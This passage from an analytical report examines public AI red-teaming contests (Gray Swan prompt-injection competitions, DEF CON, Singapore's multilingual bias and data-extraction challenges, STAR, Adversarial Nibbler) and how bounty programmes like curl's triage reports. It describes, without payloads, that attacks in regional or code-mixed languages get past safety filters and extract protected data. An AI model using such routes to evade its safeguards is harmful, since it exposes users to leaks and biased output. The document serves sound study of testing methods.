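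Success was less concentrated at DEF CON. The three winners had 58 accepted submissions between them, about 2% of the total, although three average participants would have had about four. The rules may explain much of the difference. Each DEF CON session lasted 50 minutes and had 21 challenges, so even a very skilled tester could not get very far ahead. The overall winner had 21 submissions accepted. A competition that lasts for weeks gives a skilled person time to find a method that works and try it on every model and scenario.

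Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of people who attacked a model and the model's attack success rate. But most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, a range too narrow to show what happens when a pool doubles or shrinks to a tenth of its size.

The organisers could use their existing records to draw random groups of different sizes from the 464 competitors, as Faulkner did with her usability testers, and see how many flaws each group found. They could also remove the ten most successful people and count the flaws that nobody else found. Suppose the whole pool had found 100 distinct flaws. If the remaining competitors had found 95 of them, the pool would have done almost as well without its top ten. If they had found only 40, the other 60 would have been found only by those ten people. Neither competition paper reports such an analysis.

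Even if a few people do most of the useful work, a developer may need an open contest to find them. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the best performer on Gray Swan's original competition site was a Melbourne lawyer who happened to be good at getting models to break their rules. A developer looking for security testers would probably not have approached a lawyer. Once the contest had revealed the lawyer's talent, though, a developer could have hired them and would no longer have needed the crowd to find them.

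### Why more successes need not mean more flaws

In the second agent competition, the number of successes against each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts. This could mean that each success revealed a new flaw and participants were nowhere near running out, but the same pattern would appear if people kept repeating one method that worked at a constant rate.

Some of the successes came from repeating the same method. Successes against certain models rose more steeply in some periods, and Dziemian and colleagues thought this was because participants had found an effective method and reused it. They removed an attack as a duplicate only if it was identical to another attack on the same model in the same scenario, so an attack that differed by a single character counted as new. They acknowledge that some people may have submitted many attempts based on one method, and that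 they did not know how best to correct for this.

Prizes can encourage repetition too. In the 2025 competition, part of the prize money depended on the total number of successes, so participants had a reason to reuse a method, much as Anthropic's crowdworkers reused a template. The organisers also rewarded the first person to break a model, which favours new discoveries.

The two kinds of count differed greatly in the 2025 competition. Every model eventually failed in all 44 scenarios. With 22 models, there were at most 968 combinations of model and scenario, so the 62,000 successful attacks average at least 64 per combination. Once a model has failed in all 44 scenarios, more testers can't raise its count of failed scenarios, even if they find new weaknesses.

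The later competition was harder, so not every model failed in every scenario. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 13. The published rates and numbers of attempts imply about 1,700 successful attacks on Gemini and about 60 on Opus. Gemini had nearly 30 times as many successful attacks against it as Opus, but failed in fewer than three times as many scenarios.

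A count of methods would be a better measure of what the pool added. Dziemian and colleagues used AI models to describe and group the approaches in the participants' submissions, then inspected the results by hand and listed 27 strategies. A strategy is not the same as a distinct flaw. Dziemian and colleagues also don't report how many of the 27 appeared in the first few days, or how many a group of 50 participants would have found. Those figures would have shown whether the later attempts and the extra people contributed anything new.

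A developer could learn more about weaknesses that models share from a few dozen successful attacks on the strongest model than from thousands on a weak one. Dziemian and colleagues took the sampled attacks that had worked on each model and tried them on the others. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models in the competition, depending on the model. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus.

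### Fixed targets

Both agent competitions told participants in advance which failure to cause. They therefore tested how many methods a pool can invent more than how many kinds of failure it can notice. A participant who saw the medical clerk give wrong doses in Tigrinya would have had nothing to submit, because none of the organisers' 44 scenarios covered it. Even a large, diverse pool could not add scenarios to the list.

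This is a smaller drawback for security, where developers often know what they want to prevent. They already know that an agent shouldn't disclose medical records, for example, but a crowd may find ways of making it do so that they haven't considered. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), similarly argues that real attackers keep changing their techniques and adapting them to particular defences, so a fixed set of known attacks soon becomes a poor test. A competition with human participants shows what determined people can do against a model that already resists the known attacks.

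The organisers at DEF CON in 2023 also set the challenges, but gave participants more freedom within them. In one, participants had to make a model contradict itself on any topic. In another, they had to elicit harmful behaviour in a different language that the model avoided in English. Participants held 2,350 conversations about extracting a hidden credit card number, but only 414 about differences between languages, even though the challenges appeared in random order. The credit card task had a clear solution and needed no second language. An open exercise can therefore leave the same gaps as a closed one if participants prefer the same challenges.

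Organisers can loosen the targets further. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that 495 people took part in an open-ended bounty on a single model at DEF CON in 2024. Organisers can also choose targets to suit a varied pool, as in a Singapore exercise on bias across nine countries. However, giving participants more freedom makes their findings harder to count and compare.

### Using a public contest to choose a small team

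An organiser who expects a few people to do most of the useful work can use a public contest to find them. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises tests of AI systems, did this in 2024. It first ran the open online exercise in which 457 people enrolled, working with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as part of NIST's pilot project on Assessing the Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser make mistakes, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers.

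The organisers then chose a small team from the 30 highest scorers to meet at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security. Kennedy and colleagues explain that, over three days, the team tested office software from four companies for six categories of risk. The team also judged whether NIST's published list of AI risks was useful for this kind of testing. That task requires more time and explanation than an organiser could easily give to hundreds of strangers.

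This arrangement is open enough to reach people the organisers don't know, but avoids the cost of a large pool for the more demanding work. It also deals with the problem that many people who sign up do very little. In a separate AI security contest, HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* reports 504 registrations but only 217 active players. Nearly all the active teams completed the introductory task, but 34% completed the last one.

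Choosing people by score is also risky, because some high scorers will only have been lucky. If all 457 people were equally skilled and each attempted 20 tasks, with a 50% chance of success on each task, the top 30 would average about 14 successes but only about 10 in the next round. Real testers differ in skill, so the top scorers should keep some of their advantage, but a longer or repeated qualifying round would identify the most skilled testers more reliably.

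The qualifying tasks also determine which talents the organiser finds. Someone who is good at getting spoilers out of a film guide may not be good at finding security problems in office software. The highest scorers may also be too alike, as the best solvers were in Hong and Page's simulations. Kennedy and colleagues do not report how many problems the CAMLIS team found or describe any other team that tested the same software, so it is unknown whether this team did better than one chosen by invitation or at random.

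### The missing comparison

None of these exercises gave a public pool and an expert team the same system and budget. The nearest thing to a comparison comes from Anthropic's 2022 study, whose researchers also tested their models informally and found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowdworkers' 38,961 attacks. This is good evidence that a large set of attacks can miss important types, and that people who know the system well can find some of them.

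It doesn't show that the researchers would have won a fair contest, because they had built the models, whereas the crowdworkers did not know which model they were attacking. Ganguli and colleagues don't say how much time the internal testing took, or how many of the crowd's findings the researchers would have missed. The crowdworkers were also paid for conversations rather than for finding new kinds of failure, and might have found more kinds with a different incentive.

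Developers now often use several kinds of testers on one model, but this doesn't amount to a comparison either. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the tests on the first model from Reflection, a company that makes models anyone can download. Two outside firms spent a total of 1,500 hours red-teaming the model, the company's own testers made more than 2,000 attempts over 96 hours, and Reflection also entered it in a public competition. The report doesn't give the number of distinct flaws each group found, so a reader can't tell which found the most for its cost.

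The cost of a public pool is also hard to estimate. Prizes came to about $86 per participant in each of the two agent competitions, which would buy very little of a security specialist's time. But this figure excludes the cost of running the models, building the website and judging the attempts, and the unpaid time of participants who won little or nothing.

### The 2026 relaunch

Gray Swan now runs its agent competition regularly. Reflection's report lists rounds in late 2025 and early 2026, then in April, June, July and August. On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its competition site with its largest contest so far. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection put up $300,000 in prizes for prompt injection attacks, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November.

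The larger prizes don't necessarily bring in more useful testers. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to test the most advanced models. When the site opened in September 2024, participants could usually break even the better-protected chatbots within about a day. Models have since become more resistant, and testing an agent takes much more technical knowledge than getting a chatbot to say something it shouldn't. About 15,000 people had joined the site's online community, and Fredrikson said the number would have fallen if the company had not worked hard to keep people interested.

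If he is right, membership numbers are becoming a worse measure of how much technical testing a public pool can do. A thousand people who each have almost no chance of breaking a well-protected agent may add less to the search for such attacks than one expert. They may still notice wrong medical advice or an insulting answer in their own language, because that takes no skill in attacking software, but that isn't part of the new contest.

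Fredrikson told Kahn that an undergraduate, even one from a non-technical subject, could probably become fairly competent without years of experience. The new site therefore offers beginners' challenges between the main competitions, along with certificates that show what people have learned. Gray Swan will invite the best performers to help test systems for its clients. The company also runs private competitions for AI developers, in which vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes test models that lack their usual safeguards.

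## What language, culture and personal experience add

Several exercises since 2023 have recruited people for their local knowledge, such as which answers would offend people in their home towns. That knowledge alone is of little use in a security competition. The exercises' results help to test an assumption behind the shared-background calculation, that people of one background can find flaws that others miss.

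### Two ways background can matter

A tester's background may affect what she thinks to try. Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) report in *Going PLACES* that a participant in Ghana asked an image generator for a picture of an Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery. The Ewe are a West African people, but the model drew a white man operating on a sheep. Almost anyone would see the picture was wrong, but few people outside the region would have asked for it.

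Background may also affect what a tester notices. In a test held in English in Singapore, a model wrote a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners. It gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunkard an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. The tester flagged the answer because the names matched local stereotypes about each group's vices, according to the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency. A tester from Norway might not have recognised the stereotypes.

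The distinction affects whom a developer needs to recruit. If outsiders make the right requests but overlook the harm, local people can review the answers the developer already has. That review can't cover requests that no outsider made.

A flaw is found only if a tester triggers it and a judge objects to the result, so the chance of finding it in one session is roughly the product of those two probabilities. Suppose the insurer's chatbot recommends a cremation package to customers who ask what their policy pays towards a Muslim funeral, although Islam forbids cremation. A Muslim tester has a 20% chance of asking this question in one session, and a Muslim judge has a 90% chance of objecting to the answer. For non-Muslim testers and judges, the chances are 2% and 30%. Ten testers work one session each, and a different judge reads each transcript.

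| Testers | Judges | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim | Muslim | 86% |
| Muslim | Others | 46% |
| Others | Muslim | 17% |
| Others | Others | 6% |

With these invented numbers, changing the testers helps more than changing the judges. Changing the judges would help more if outsiders often triggered the flaw but seldom recognised it, as with the prisoners' names.

### Singapore's exercise across nine countries

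In November 2024, IMDA and Humane Intelligence brought 54 people to Singapore to look for cultural bias in four language models. The participants came from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. The organisers chose them with the help of an institute in each country, and sought experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies rather than in AI.

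Before the event, participants met online to collect examples of bias and vote on which kinds mattered most in their countries. The organisers based the discussion on BBQ, a benchmark that covers nine kinds of social bias found in the United States. Participants from five of the nine countries ranked prejudice about regions within their country among their top three concerns, and those from India ranked caste first. BBQ has no category for either. Vietnamese participants raised bias against younger people, because their society tends to treat age as a sign of wisdom. Participants had added new kinds of bias to the organisers' list before anyone tested a model.

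In the test, participants tried to elicit four common types of bias and any that were unique to their country. They did this once in English, using local names and customs, and once in a regional language. The organisers hid the models' names and told participants to behave like ordinary users rather than attackers. Participants earned more points for eliciting bias in fewer messages, and bonuses for covering several types.

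In half a day, the testers flagged 2,209 answers, and judges accepted 1,335 of these as biased. The testers needed only one message to get about 86% of the accepted answers.

| Type of bias | Flagged in English | Share accepted | Flagged in regional languages | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 218 | 47% | 352 | 70% |
| Geography or national identity | 180 | 49% | 330 | 65% |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 207 | 56% | 298 | 64% |
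| Wealth and social status | 145 | 46% | 281 | 66% |
| Unique to one country | 79 | 44% | 119 | 77% |
| All | 829 | 49% | 1,380 | 67% |

IMDA takes the higher figures for regional languages as a sign that safeguards may work less well outside English, but warns that the testers' fluency somewhat affected the figures. The table is only weak evidence for this interpretation because its percentages, like DEF CON's acceptance rates, cover only the answers that participants flagged.

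The judges also differed by language. Staff affiliated with IMDA scored the English answers, while each country appointed someone who knew the regional language to score the rest. The gap between English and regional languages is widest, at 33 percentage points, for biases unique to one country. Perhaps the models knew least about these biases in the regional languages. But a judge from another country would also be most likely to overlook these biases, so the result doesn't separate the two ways in which background matters.

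Some individual failures show the value of varied testers better than the percentages do. One model agreed with an insulting explanation of a Thai idiom about older women, though Thais often use the idiom for someone clever or experienced. Another, asked in Hindi for visionary figures in social work from North India, listed only people with Hindu-sounding names. Testing only in English would not have produced either answer, and a reader who knew nothing about India might not have seen a problem with the second, even in translation.

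Much of what the local testers found was familiar, though. In every country, models linked women with caregiving and men with business, as they might in an American test. The organisers did not have a group of outsiders do the same tasks, so it is unclear how much the local testers added.

IMDA and Humane Intelligence followed this with an online round in December 2024. It drew 308 people from seven countries and added Tamil. Participants flagged 3,104 answers, and judges accepted 1,887 (61%) of them.

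The next exercise suggests that language matters for security too. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes how over 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps. One participant needed more than an hour to get the data from an app in English, but got it immediately from the same app in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. This is one person's experience with one app, and if she tried English first, what she learned may have helped her in Khmer. But the exercise's final report also found the weakness more pronounced in regional languages than in English, according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*. A security team that works only in English could therefore miss data leaks as well as culturally offensive output.

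### Steering and matching testers

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to separate how people's backgrounds affect their testing from how they affect their judging. In January 2024, they had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with one of the company's language models, and 286 people, many of whom had also been testers, judge the results. *STAR* describes how they generated different instructions for each conversation, which named a rule for the model to break, how aggressive the tester should be and what sort of use to imitate, such as looking for information. The tester chose the topic. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, defined by race, gender or both.

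Most red-teamers in earlier studies, including Anthropic's crowdworkers, were white and had no disability. The Google DeepMind researchers tried to recruit a more even mix, then assigned half of the attacks on each group to its members and half to other people. Members of the targeted group usually judged these conversations, but the researchers also collected some judgements from outsiders for comparison.

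| What the researchers measured | Members of the targeted group | Others | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges who said the model broke the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Judges who said it broke the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

Judgements about hate speech varied with the judge's background. Across both rules combined, members of the targeted group saw a violation in 45% of cases, compared with 38% or 39% for outsiders. (The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders, which does not match its tables.) Most conversations were judged only by members of the targeted group or only by outsiders, so part of the gap could come from differences between the conversations.

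The two groups of judges also objected to different things. Members of the targeted group more often marked indirect references and supposedly flattering stereotypes as violations. Outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark, and they gave it more credit for disclaimers. A pool drawn from only one group would miss some of what the other noticed, even if both had flagged the same number of conversations.

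*STAR* cites several earlier studies in which race, gender or region influenced how people judged offensive or adversarial content. One is the 2023 paper on DICES, a dataset built to study diversity in safety evaluations of conversational AI.

The attack results are harder to interpret. Members of a group were no better than outsiders at making the model break the assigned rule. But the instructions already specified which group to target and for what kind of harm, so outsiders were given part of what members might have contributed unprompted. Members and outsiders may also have exposed different flaws while succeeding about equally often.

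The steering worked with a small pool. The testers spread their attacks fairly evenly over the chosen groups, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, for which the researchers could not recruit enough people. The even spread also revealed a pattern that a looser test might have hidden. Overall, the model was no more likely to produce stereotypes about one race than another, or about one gender than another, but it was more likely to produce them about women of colour than about white men.

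It is less clear whether steering broadened coverage, as the paper's abstract claims. The researchers sorted conversations from their own study, Anthropic's 2022 study and the 2023 DEF CON exercise into 20 themes. The three most common themes made up 56% of the steered conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. Steering let the organisers cover the areas they had chosen without a larger pool of testers, but by this measure the conversations as a whole were no more varied than those from the open exercises.

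Two judges scored each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their scores. If they differed by two points or more, a third person read both explanations and gave a verdict. These arbitrators usually agreed in part with each judge. Many disputes were about what a rule meant, for example whether a story that contains a stereotype promotes it. Agreement between judges was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Judging took 1,622 hours, slightly more than the testing.

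### From an open contest to local groups

Adversarial Nibbler, a public online contest, relied instead on volunteers, who looked for innocent-looking requests that made image generators produce harmful pictures. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) reports on the first round, which ran from July to October 2023. Of the 214 people who tried at least one request, 88 submitted something, and one person supplied about 37% of the submissions.

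The organisers hoped to reach diverse communities, but the volunteers came mainly from places where the contest was easy to hear about. Judging by website visits, about 57% were in North America, 21% in Asia, 13% in Europe and 7% in Latin America, with hardly any in Africa. The organisers advertised on X and Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, and held events at American universities. The main rewards, a place on a leaderboard and a chance to publish, appealed mostly to academics.

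Five professional raters checked each submission. Participants labelled 821 submissions as sexually explicit, and a majority of the raters gave that label to 769. Participants labelled 407 as showing stereotypes or bias, but a majority of the raters saw bias in only three. Quaye and colleagues suspect that people's backgrounds influence what they regard as bias, and they acknowledge that their 14 raters were probably much less diverse than the participants. Some participants may also have been too quick to see bias. Participants earned more points when more raters found a picture unsafe, so anyone who wanted to climb the leaderboard had a reason to look for nudity rather than a stereotype that only their own community would recognise.

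Google DeepMind and its partners later took the contest's interface to places that few of its volunteers came from. Rastogi and colleagues worked with universities in Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, and Mangalore and Phagwara in India. They avoided capital cities and, in India, the largest cities. Each university recruited up to 200 students and up to 15 staff, who gave the students daily feedback and checked their submissions. Over 12 weeks, at least 524 people submitted about 26,000 pictures that they considered harmful.

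Many of the failures would have been hard for people outside the culture to find. A model gave the Hindu goddess Saraswati a guitar instead of her traditional veena, confused the festival of Diwali with Holi, and replaced regional Indian dishes with burgers and chips. When a participant in Karnataka asked for a picture of a child greeting an elder respectfully, the model showed a handshake, but the participant expected the child to touch the elder's feet. Some participants in Nigeria objected to a picture of a cat's eye because people there associate cats with witchcraft. Most of these failures don't clearly fit developers' usual categories of harm, such as violence or nudity.

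The statistical comparison with the original contest is more mixed. On a map of requests arranged by meaning, the local groups' requests formed separate clusters around subjects such as religion in India, but all four also shared themes of violence, nudity and occupations. The contest's volunteers mentioned something specific to a culture in 74% of their requests, compared with 58% for the local groups. However, the volunteers' references leaned heavily towards art, while the local groups covered a wider range of cultural subjects and referred more often to food, places, rituals and social relations.

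Rastogi and colleagues also counted 25 to 55 languages in each regional dataset, compared with 21 in the contest. Each regional dataset had about twice as many distinct requests as the contest, which probably explains part of the difference. Software identified the languages and may have made mistakes, since it found enough Japanese in the data from Ghana, Nigeria and India to analyse separately.

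Many people in these regions mix English with a local language in one sentence. Rastogi and colleagues ran such requests through two automatic safety filters, first as written and then with the local words translated into English. Of the requests that each filter flagged in English, the first filter let through 39% in their original form, and the second let through 25%. The second filter judged 5.3% of all requests unsafe only in English and 5.0% unsafe only in the mixed form, so it flagged almost the same share of requests in both forms. Mixing languages mainly changed which requests this filter flagged, and an English-only test would not have shown which harmful requests it let through.

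The students and the contest's volunteers differed in more than background. The research team trained the students, gave them weekly comments and encouraged them to draw on their surroundings and their own lives. Most of the students were paid, and they tested a different set of image generators. Students in Ohio with the same training might also have produced more varied requests than the volunteers did, although they probably wouldn't have thought of the Ewe surgeon.

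### What a background label leaves out

An organiser can't observe what a person knows about a culture, so recruitment usually relies on labels such as nationality or race. These labels can be very broad. For example, *STAR*'s instructions treated Asian people as one racial group, and all its participants lived in the United States. In Singapore, participants from nine Asian countries disagreed about which prejudices were most important. An organiser who asked a Korean-American to speak for Asian people in general would probably have learned nothing about caste in India.

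People in the same group also differ from one another. Suppose we pick at random one hate speech judgement by a member of the targeted group and one by an outsider. If the two judgements are independent, as they would be for unrelated conversations, the rates in *STAR* imply that only the member sees a violation about 30% of the time, only the outsider does about 20% of the time, and they give the same verdict the other half of the time. Recruiting from targeted groups would make a large set of judges somewhat more likely to see violations, but a person's group doesn't predict her verdict well.

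Participants chosen through institutions may not represent their country. Japan's six participants in the Singapore exercise came from two universities, a centre for language model research, Japan's AI Safety Institute and a deep learning association (University of Tokyo, 2024). They may all have known a great deal about Japanese society, but they were unlikely to include many people who had left school early or who rarely used a computer. In the later study, all the Nigerian participants were at one university in Kano, so they could hardly represent the whole country. Their results differed from those of the other three groups, with more hate and harassment and more attacks on race or ethnicity. The difference could come from life in Kano, from how that university ran the exercise, or from both.

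The Singapore exercise also had few people, an average of six per country. Even if the organisers had picked six at random, there would have been a 53% chance (0.9⁶) that none of them had a concern shared by one person in ten. IMDA acknowledges that such small groups may not reflect the diversity within each country, and notes that an Indian government programme hopes to run a similar exercise for more of India's regions and languages.

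Local participants can also be wrong. One flagged a model because it suggested only cities in Bihar to a man from that Indian state who was looking for a partner. IMDA thought penalising the model might be unfair, since many people in India look for a partner from their own region. In some other cases, a tester forced a model to choose between two groups, and the model may simply have picked whichever came first.

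Organisers can also misuse representation. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, write that safety evaluations often leave out the people a system affects or include them only as tokens. Consulting people doesn't necessarily give them any power over which harms count. If an organiser invites one member of a minority and treats a lack of complaints as approval, the group may be worse off than if the organiser had invited nobody, because the developer will believe it has checked for harms to that group.

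### Knowledge that outsiders lack

These objections are mostly about how to find people with the relevant knowledge, and they don't show that a developer can do without that knowledge. An expert team could have learned that the Ewe are an ethnic group, but only after somebody realised that the name might cause trouble. *STAR* suggests that organisers elsewhere could replace "race" with "caste" in its instructions. The change is easy, but an organiser would first have to know that caste matters, which groups to name and how people insult each of them indirectly.

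In a related argument for public exercises, Kennedy and colleagues say that general lists of AI risks are hard to apply without knowing the norms of the place where people will use a system. This argument is weak for leaks of private records, but a tester needs local knowledge to judge whether a picture of a ritual is disrespectful, and may need it to notice that a translated safety warning is weaker than the original.

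Once local testers have found a failure, other people can often check for it. IMDA plans to use the Singapore data to build automatic tests, because testing and judging by hand took a lot of work. A developer could then check, without employing a Thai speaker each time, whether a new model still gets the Thai idiom wrong. But the developer would still need Thai speakers to find failures that the recorded tests don't cover, and to notice when slang or customs have changed.

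An organiser can avoid some of the trouble with labels by recruiting people for what they know. To test Tigrinya-language advice about medicines, an organiser would do better to look for people who speak the language and have cared for a sick child than to aim for a certain number of Eritreans. Two or three such people might be enough for a question this narrow. For customs that vary from town to town, an organiser would need more people and a way to reach those who wouldn't answer an advertisement. The universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India reached such people through their own staff.

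This kind of testing can also be hard on the testers, who may spend weeks producing insults to their own religion or community. Rastogi and colleagues paid for a counsellor for the students in Punjab, and about 39% of them used the service.

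## How submissions become confirmed flaws

After the pharmacy assistant reports that the insurer's chatbot gave her an adult's dose for a child, someone at the insurer has to read her message, reproduce the failure, decide how much it matters and change the chatbot before customers are any safer. Every report adds to this work, even the worthless ones, and usually only a few members of staff do it.

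### From receipt to repair

Under the *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, a member of the security team first replies to a report to show that a human has seen it. The team then investigates and either accepts the report or explains why it rejected it.

To investigate the wrong dose, staff ask the chatbot the same question in Tigrinya perhaps 20 times, since its answers vary, and find someone who can read the replies. They then look for duplicates, such as an earlier report about a different medicine that may have the same cause. They also judge how severe the flaw is, which determines what the engineers repair first. Finally, the engineers change the chatbot and ask the question again to see whether the change worked.

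Checking can take as long as testing, as it did in Google DeepMind's *STAR* study. A developer that enlarges its tester pool without hiring more checkers may therefore gain much less than it expects.

Suppose the insurer's staff have 360 hours a month to check reports. Each report takes three hours, so they can check 120. A small pool sends 40 reports that describe 10 distinct flaws, and the staff confirm all 10. The insurer then opens the test to the public and receives 400 reports, of which 320 are mistaken or trivial. The other 80 describe 40 distinct flaws, each reported twice. If the staff pick 120 reports at random, they have a 51% chance (1 − 0.7²) of picking at least one of the two reports of any given flaw, so they confirm about 20 flaws.

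The public has sent ten times as many reports and found four times as many flaws, but the number of confirmed flaws has only doubled. Checking every report would take 1,200 hours.

A quick first look at each report would help. If ten minutes per report is enough to discard half of the worthless ones, the staff can fully check 98 of the remaining 240 and confirm about 26 flaws. If they also discard one in five valid reports, they confirm about 23. The valid reports they discard most often would probably be the ones that look strange to them, such as a complaint about a language none of them reads.

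### The 2024 exercise at DEF CON

The organisers of the 2024 exercise at DEF CON had two days to deal with 200 reports from 495 participants. Participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and a separate filter meant to block harmful requests and answers. *To Err is AI* reports that the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

Participants had to find flaws that the model card did not disclose. A model card is a document in which a developer states what a model is for and how well it performs. The organisers had deliberately overstated some of the claims in this one. The judges asked whether each problem was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model card.

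A single bad answer seldom contradicts a claim about averages. One claim in the model card, according to a prizewinner's account for CSET, was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. If a tester asks 20 such questions and the model answers two, it has refused only 90%. But a model that refuses exactly 95% on average would do at least that badly 26% of the time. If the model answers 20 questions out of 200, the refusal rate is again 90%, but a model that meets the standard would do that badly less than 0.5% of the time.

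A tester could also mislead the judges by submitting only the failures. The organisers' software made this harder by recording every request and answer. Spot checks showed that several participants' arguments did not match their own data.

The organisers compared judging a report to reviewing a short scientific paper. They fully reviewed only the reports that passed quicker checks, and they sent most reports back at the first stage. The most common reason was that the participant gave an example of a known kind of failure without showing that it was systematic.

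This standard frustrated people used to ordinary security work, where one working attack is enough. On the first day, the judges therefore began paying $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. The small prizes kept people interested but also encouraged them to mass-produce jailbreaks, and by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying $50 for those. One security engineer, annoyed by both the original standard and the later restriction, went on to earn $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid. The organisers believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

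The winner of the prize for the best single submission, who also wrote the CSET account, looked for uses that the model card failed to rule out. He showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. He first submitted eight examples. The judges told him the report was promising but needed 20 examples, so he added 12 more. They then amended the model card to warn against relying on the model for professional advice.

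This corrected the documentation but left the model unchanged. The organisers think the warning makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the mistakes of lawyers who have submitted invented cases to courts. They give no evidence for this, and the warning can help only people who read model cards.

The judges had trouble with some reports because whether an answer was harmful depended on why the user wanted it, or on the law and customs of the user's country. Other reports needed specialist knowledge, and the organisers were lucky to have legal experts nearby. The organisers suspect they could judge every report partly because the hackers had such similar experience, and they expect reports from a wider public to need more kinds of expertise. They advise a developer that can't judge reports about a particular use to consider prohibiting that use.

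They also discovered during the event that they had connected the filter to the model more permissively than they had intended. Some of the jailbreaks therefore exposed a set-up mistake, which a developer could correct without retraining anything.

On the second day, the organisers required all submissions to be in English because the judges struggled to grade answers in languages such as Japanese and Korean. The rule saved time, but it also excluded flaws that appear only in other languages, and finding those flaws is among the best reasons to recruit varied testers. The Singapore exercise avoided the problem by using judges from each country. A developer that recruits testers in many languages needs judges who can read all of them.

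### What machine-written reports did to curl

At DEF CON, judges could explain to participants in person what a good report looked like, and the organisers think the event would have failed without this help. Online bounties don't offer help in person. It has also become easy to have an AI model write a convincing report, whether or not the flaw exists.

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, saw a surge of worthless reports through 2025 and early 2026. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* mentions seven submissions within 16 hours, and 20 since the start of 2026. According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg first made people declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Shaming them in public helped somewhat, but not enough. The project ended its bounty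 on 1 February 2026, mainly to remove the financial incentive for sending junk.

In March, curl resumed taking reports through HackerOne after trying another site. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* in April that junk reports were no longer a problem, although nearly every report now showed signs of AI use. The team was confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the surge in reports. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was itself more than twice the rate of earlier years.

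About five in six reports were still not vulnerabilities, but more of those than before identified some other kind of bug. In one week in April, the team received seven reports and confirmed one. Other reports in that period described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation, according to Stenberg's weekly email, *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*.

Ending the bounty may have driven away people who hoped for easy money. But that can't be the whole explanation, because people from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had noticed the same trend. He asked in an informal poll on social media, so the responses don't show how widespread the improvement was. Better AI tools are the most likely shared cause.

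Even competent reporters can have a low share of their reports confirmed. In early June, a security engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl's code in cooperation with OpenAI and produced a list of 22 issues. The project was treating only one of them as a confirmed vulnerability at the time of *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

Good reports can take more staff time than bad ones, because someone also has to write, test and publish a fix. By early June, curl was receiving more than one report a day on average, according to *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*. A week later, the team had 18 vulnerabilities waiting to be announced with the next release. Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, announced that the team would take a holiday and accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August.

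He expected a flood of reports when the form reopened, but only seven came in the first week, and the team confirmed one of them as a low-severity vulnerability (*[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*). Reports remained infrequent the following week, though one came from a researcher whose AI had badly misled him (*[Daniel's week] August 14, 2026*). The current tools may have already found most of what they could in curl, or their users may have moved on to other software, but two weeks is too short a time to tell.

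Stenberg also noticed that people were now sending duplicate reports too detailed for humans to have written independently. If 200 people run the same AI model over the same code, they may find little more than one person would, but the project still has to read all 200 reports.

The project also opened part of the checking to the public. Since October 26, Stenberg has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly and to keep only high or critical ones private. In a later post, Stenberg invited readers to question the team's assessments, review proposed repairs and correct the published descriptions. An insurer with no Tigrinya speakers on its staff could also use outside help with checking. The drawback of public reporting is that attackers can read the reports too, and someone who underestimates a flaw may reveal a dangerous one before it is repaired. People who are unsure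 about severity can still report privately.

### What a bounty's rules leave out

A developer can also reduce the work by refusing some kinds of report in advance, as OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty does with jailbreaks and with prompt injection that works less than half the time. The 50% threshold lets staff confirm a report in a few attempts. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Staff would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing an attack that works one time in 20.

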